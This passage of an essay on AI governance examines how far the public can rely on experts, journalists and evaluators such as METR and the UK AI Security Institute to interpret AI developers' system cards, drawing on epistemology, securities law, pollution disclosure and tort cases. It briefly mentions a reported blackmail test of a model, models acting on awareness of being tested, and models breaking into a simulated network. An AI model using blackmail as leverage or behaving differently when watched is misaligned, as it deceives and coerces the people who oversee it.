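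How much a second expert's agreement should raise a reader's confidence depends on whether the experts reached their views independently. Suppose an expert calls a model safe 80% of the time when it is safe and 20% of the time when it isn't. Her saying so multiplies the odds that it is safe by 0.8/0.2, or 4. A reader who began with even odds should now be 80% confident. If a second, equally reliable expert independently reaches the same view, the odds rise to 16 to 1, or about 94%. If he repeats whatever she says, the odds stay at 4 to 1.

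Goldman gives a general formula for this. Let X and Y stand for the two experts' statements that the model is safe, and S for its actually being safe:

P(X and Y | S) / P(X and Y | not S) = [P(X | S) / P(X | not S)] × [P(Y | X and S) / P(Y | X and not S)]

The last fraction measures what the second expert's agreement adds. It equals 1, so his agreement adds nothing, whenever he is as likely to agree with her when she is wrong as when she is right, even if he agrees only 40% of the time. Twenty newspapers that repeat METR's conclusion therefore make it no more credible than METR alone did. METR's agreement with Anthropic that the risk is low does add something, because METR ran some tests of its own and has disagreed with Anthropic on other points. But it adds less than a fully independent opinion would, since Anthropic supplied the internal evidence.

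Goldman thinks a track record may be the best evidence of expertise. Only an astronomer can predict an eclipse, but anyone can look up on the day and see whether the astronomer was right. Predictions of catastrophe are harder to check. Suppose one expert puts the risk at 1% a year and another at 0.1%. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is about 90% if the first is right and 99% if the second is. Ten years without one would therefore multiply the odds in the second expert's favour by only 1.1.

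Smaller predictions are more useful. AISI expected its simulated network to withstand the models for longer than it did, and METR's staff had not expected to find much acceleration at Anthropic. Two cases are weak evidence, but in both, careful outsiders underestimated how fast the models were improving.

In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, Anderson (2011) is more hopeful about lay readers. She argues that anyone with a high school education and access to the web can check an expert's qualifications, look for signs of dishonesty, and see whether the expert answers critics. In her example, a man who denies evolution says there are no transitional fossils. A palaeontologist lists a series of them leading to modern whales, and the man repeats that there are none. A listener who knows no biology can tell that he hasn't answered the palaeontologist.

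A lay reader could apply the same test to the dispute over OpenAI's missing risk tiers. In its reported reply, OpenAI did not say where to find its overall assessment of loss of control, and a reader can notice that without technical training.

Anderson applied her method to climate change. With simple searches, she found a survey in which 97% of climatologists who actively published on the subject agreed that human activity contributes significantly to warming. Even so, the share of Americans who believed that humans had caused it fell from 61% in 2007 to 50% in 2010. Anderson attributes this partly to news reports that balance scientists against weak sources, and partly to people's habit of trusting experts who share their values. In one study, when well-qualified authors warned of a high climate risk, 89% of people with egalitarian and communitarian values considered them trustworthy experts,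 compared with 23% of people with hierarchical and individualist values.

Climate change was also an easier case because the experts had reached a consensus. Anderson advises laypeople to suspend judgement until there is one. AI experts still disagree widely about the chance of a catastrophe, so by her rule a lay reader should not take a side. An individual can remain undecided, but a legislature has to decide whether to let developers continue.

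Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, doubts that novices can use such tests to settle a real dispute. An industry's spokesperson can rehearse quick answers. People who reject a consensus can dismiss it as groupthink, and judging whether experts rely too much on one another takes knowledge of the field. Levy thinks people mostly use these criteria to extend the trust they already have to new sources, so they get little help choosing well unless they already trust good sources.

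Levy is convincing about close technical disputes, such as whether METR chose the right baseline. Anderson's tests still catch cruder failures, such as an ignored question or an undeclared payment. A developer therefore cannot count on a correct expert review to persuade anyone, but it can make the review easier to judge by stating who paid for it, what the reviewer saw and what the developer removed.

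### When a listener can learn from a speaker

In *The Democratic Dilemma* (1998), the political scientists Arthur Lupia and Mathew McCubbins examined how voters who know little about politics could still make reasonable choices. In their theory, a voter can learn from a speaker who has the knowledge she lacks, as long as the speaker also has a reason to tell the truth. Wanting the same outcome as the voter is one such reason. If their interests differ, the speaker can still have a reason to be truthful if lying is penalised, someone is likely to verify the statement, or making it takes visible effort or money. The voter also has to recognise that the speaker is knowledgeable and has a reason to be truthful, or she will ignore good advice.

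In a laboratory experiment, people predicted the results of coin tosses they could not see. Another person, who might have seen the coin, told them heads or tails. When that person earned money from wrong predictions, listeners had little reason to follow the advice. They had much more reason once the experimenters introduced a penalty for lying or a good chance that the advice would be verified.

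How well a penalty deters lying depends on how likely verification is to catch the lie. Suppose a consultant can earn $10,000 by calling an unsafe model safe, and the fine for lying is $50,000. If the chance of detection is 10%, the expected fine is $5,000, so the consultant still expects to profit from lying. If the chance is 30%, the expected fine rises to $15,000, which is more than the consultant would earn.

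| Intermediary | Knowledge | Shared interest with the people at risk | Outside force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron's analysts | Public filings with important gaps | Weak, since their banks wanted Enron's business | Little before the collapse |
| Prescribing doctor | The manufacturer's warning and the patient's history | Usually strong | The patient can sue |
| Journalist reading a system card | The published text | Mixed, since readers want accuracy and also drama | Anyone can compare the article with the card |
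| METR | Some private evidence | Fairly strong, but METR needs developers' cooperation | Readers can't check what Anthropic redacted |
| UK AI Security Institute | Unreleased models, if the developer agrees | Strong for British voters, weaker for others | Parliament can question ministers |

A prescribing doctor does well on every criterion, which helps explain why courts let drug companies rely on doctors to warn patients. Among the AI intermediaries, those who know more are harder to check. Anyone can catch a journalist who misquotes a card, but readers can't tell whether METR has misjudged evidence that Anthropic has removed. Giving a second evaluator the same access would allow some checking without publishing the company's secrets.

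### The missing price

The theory behind US securities law avoids most of these difficulties. After an analyst found a defect, his trading lowered the share price before the retired teacher bought, so the teacher did not have to hear from the analyst or decide whether to believe him.

The public gets no discount for bearing the risks that AI developers disclose, such as the risk to patients when an AI-assisted attack disables a hospital's computers. Insurance is probably the nearest substitute. An insurer that reads AISI's results could charge a hospital less for improving its defences. But insurers care about the losses they have agreed to cover, and Anthropic's prospectus warns that insurers might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

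The securities analogy fails at its most important step because AI risk has no market price. In the stock market, expert reading protects other people almost automatically, because the price reflects what the experts learn. Without a price, it protects them only if someone uses what the experts learn to reduce the danger, or tells people who can protect themselves. Securities law is therefore a good precedent for a developer to write for experts, but a poor one for informing only them.

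### Pollution figures and the people who used them

The best reply to this objection comes from pollution reporting. In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Two years later the US Congress passed a law that required manufacturers to report how much of each of about 300 toxic chemicals every plant released, but did not limit the amounts. The Environmental Protection Agency put the figures in a public database, the Toxics Release Inventory, and published the first set in June 1989.

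Few people living near a chemical plant would have studied the database, but reporters and campaigners did. The National Wildlife Federation, for example, published the *Toxic 500*, a ranking of the largest polluters.

James Hamilton measured the reaction in *Pollution as News* (1995). The higher a company's figures were, the more likely newspapers were to write about its pollution. On the day the agency released the data, publicly traded companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in market value, adjusted for overall market movements. The loss grew by about $236,000 for each additional chemical a company reported.

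Most shareholders did not breathe the fumes themselves. They presumably sold because they expected other people to make the pollution expensive for the company, through lawsuits, clean-up orders, stricter rules or protests. The share price could reflect harm to the neighbours only because someone could make the company pay for it. In *Information as Regulation* (1997), Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen found that the companies whose shares fell most later cut their emissions more than others in their industries. That suggests investors passed on some of the pressure, although the same publicity also reached regulators, customers and employees.

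Some managers acted before the public had seen the figures. In June 1988, a year before the figures were first released, Monsanto's chief executive promised to cut the company's toxic air emissions by 90% by the end of 1992. Monsanto had just been required to add up its emissions and knew that the public would soon see the total.

Reported releases of the original chemicals fell by nearly half between 1988 and 1999. Disclosure does not explain the whole drop, because Congress also tightened air-pollution law in 1990. The National Wildlife Federation argued in *Phantom Reductions* (1990) that some of the early cuts came from changes in how plants counted their releases. Even so, people near many plants probably breathed cleaner air because of a database they had never heard of. Expert and semi-expert readers can therefore protect the public even without a market price, by making it costly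 for a company to go on causing harm.

The inventory was much easier to use than a system card, though. It listed how many pounds of a named chemical a plant at a known address had released. A reporter could put two million pounds in context by seeing that the plant across the river had released a tenth as much. AI developers have no common unit for reporting risk. Anthropic calls one risk "low" and OpenAI calls another "Critical", but each company writes its own definitions, and California's law lets them continue to do so.

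This kind of pressure would be more likely if every developer had to report a few measures in the same way. But the dispute about plants' counting methods shows that Nguyen's warning applies here too. A company that wants a better number will look for the easiest way to get one, so common measures would need outside verification.

### Reasonable reliance on readers of a system card

When a supplier relies on its buyer to warn others, American courts weigh how serious the risk is, how likely the buyer is to pass the warning on, and whether the supplier could have warned people itself. No court has applied this test to a system card, but the test suits the moral question well.

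The severity of the risk is a strong reason against relying on others to warn the public. A catastrophe of the kind California's law covers could kill dozens of people, and Anthropic's prospectus warns of risks to humanity's existence. Small gaps in the warnings also matter more when attackers can exploit them. Suppose 90% of 6,000 hospitals improve their defences after hearing that a new model can break into networks like theirs. That would prevent most of the harm from accidents that strike at random, but an attacker can look for the 600 hospitals that missed the warning.

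How likely readers are to pass on a warning depends on what they find. The press quickly spread news of the blackmail test and AISI's break-ins, which were easy to describe, and a developer could reasonably have expected that. It would have much less reason to expect a newspaper to explain how often a model acted on its awareness of being tested. Journalists also have no legal duty to warn, unlike a buyer, and a news site that earns commissions has more reason to cover a model's price than its monitoring. METR and AISI are more likely to pass on a difficult finding, provided they have access and neither the developer nor the government stops them.

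An AI developer is much better able to warn people directly than a company delivering acid by tank truck. A developer with a popular chatbot can show every user a short notice. It can also put the main danger at the top of its launch announcement, whereas Anthropic put safety fourth of five sections in November. Justice O'Hern's reasoning about drug advertising fits such developers well. People who never use AI are harder to reach, and a notice would give them little to act on. For them, warning a hospital, a regulator or a software supplier makes more sense.

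The legal test also requires that the supplier actually relied on the intermediary, which Special Electric could not show. A developer could show reliance by briefing reporters on its most serious findings, asking hospitals whether they had received a warning, or paying for a survey of what the public understood. Posting a 200-page document without any such follow-up would not be enough.

On balance, a developer can reasonably rely on others to spread a striking and clearly stated finding, but not one that takes an expert to notice or that only a confidential reviewer has seen.

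### Delegating the task and staying answerable

A duty can also allow someone else to do the work while the original party stays responsible for the result. English law calls this a non-delegable duty, a slightly misleading name because only the responsibility can't be delegated.

In July 2000, ten-year-old Annie Woodland suffered a severe brain injury during a school swimming lesson in Basildon. An outside business provided the lessons, so Essex County Council, which ran her school, employed neither the swimming teacher nor the lifeguard. In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), the UK Supreme Court held that the council would be liable for any carelessness by the contractor's staff as if it were the council's own, rejecting the council's argument that it only had to take care in choosing the contractor. A later trial found that the contractor's staff had been careless.

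Lord Sumption set out five features of such cases.

1. The injured person is a child, a patient or someone else who depends especially on the defendant for protection.
2. An existing relationship places that person in the defendant's care and implies a positive duty to protect them.
3. The person has no control over how the defendant performs the duty.
4. The defendant has handed part of this duty to someone else, together with the care and control that go with it.
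5. That other party is careless in carrying out the very task it took on.

The public clearly has no control over how a developer gives its warnings. But a developer doesn't have the public in its care as a school has its pupils, so this rule would not make the developer legally liable. Sumption mentioned a separate group of cases in which a company can be liable for its contractors' carelessness in unusually hazardous work, but he described them as anomalous and did not build on them.

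The moral reasoning applies to AI developers better than the legal rule does. A school may hire a swimming instructor, but doing so shouldn't leave an injured child with nobody to hold responsible. A developer creates the danger, profits from the model and decides what goes into the system card, while a journalist who might have explained page 140 of that card does none of these things. If the explanation never appears, it is fairer for the developer to answer for that than for the journalist or the people who were never told.

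A developer can't control the press, and a non-delegable duty would not make it responsible for every misleading headline or every person who ignores a clear warning. But this lack of control also shows that the developer has not delegated the task. Essex's contractor had agreed to teach Annie Woodland to swim, whereas no newspaper has agreed to warn anyone about a system card. A developer that wants someone else to give the warning has to find a person or organisation willing to accept the job, and then check that they do it.

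### Citing a reviewer that the company controls

An evaluator such as METR comes closest to accepting the job of assessing AI risk on the public's behalf, but the developer usually decides who gets access, what they see and what they may publish. That control affects how much the public can rely on the evaluator's approval.

Suppose a reviewer approves 90% of safe models and 30% of unsafe ones. One approval then triples the odds that a model is safe. Now suppose the company commissions three independent reviews and can publish only the ones it likes. It will have at least one approval to publish for 99.9% of safe models and for 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, of unsafe ones. A published approval then raises the odds by a factor of only about 1.5, even though every reviewer was honest.

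A veto or a redaction can have a similar effect. By November, METR had the right to disclose redactions, which removed much of the suspicion that Anthropic might publish only the findings it liked. But readers still could not see most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

American courts face a comparable problem when a company defends itself by saying it followed its lawyers' advice. Conversations with lawyers are normally confidential, but a company using this defence generally gives up that protection for communications on the same subject, because it would be unfair to show the court the helpful parts and hide the rest.

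The same principle would work for AI evaluators. Anthropic can fairly cite METR's finding that the risk from its July models was low, as long as it also cites METR's doubts. It can't fairly cite METR as proof that it informed the public about the material it removed from METR's assessment, because it stopped METR from telling anyone about that material. If Anthropic wants credit for that evidence, it could show it to a second evaluator that someone else chooses, or to a legislature that can question the company about it.
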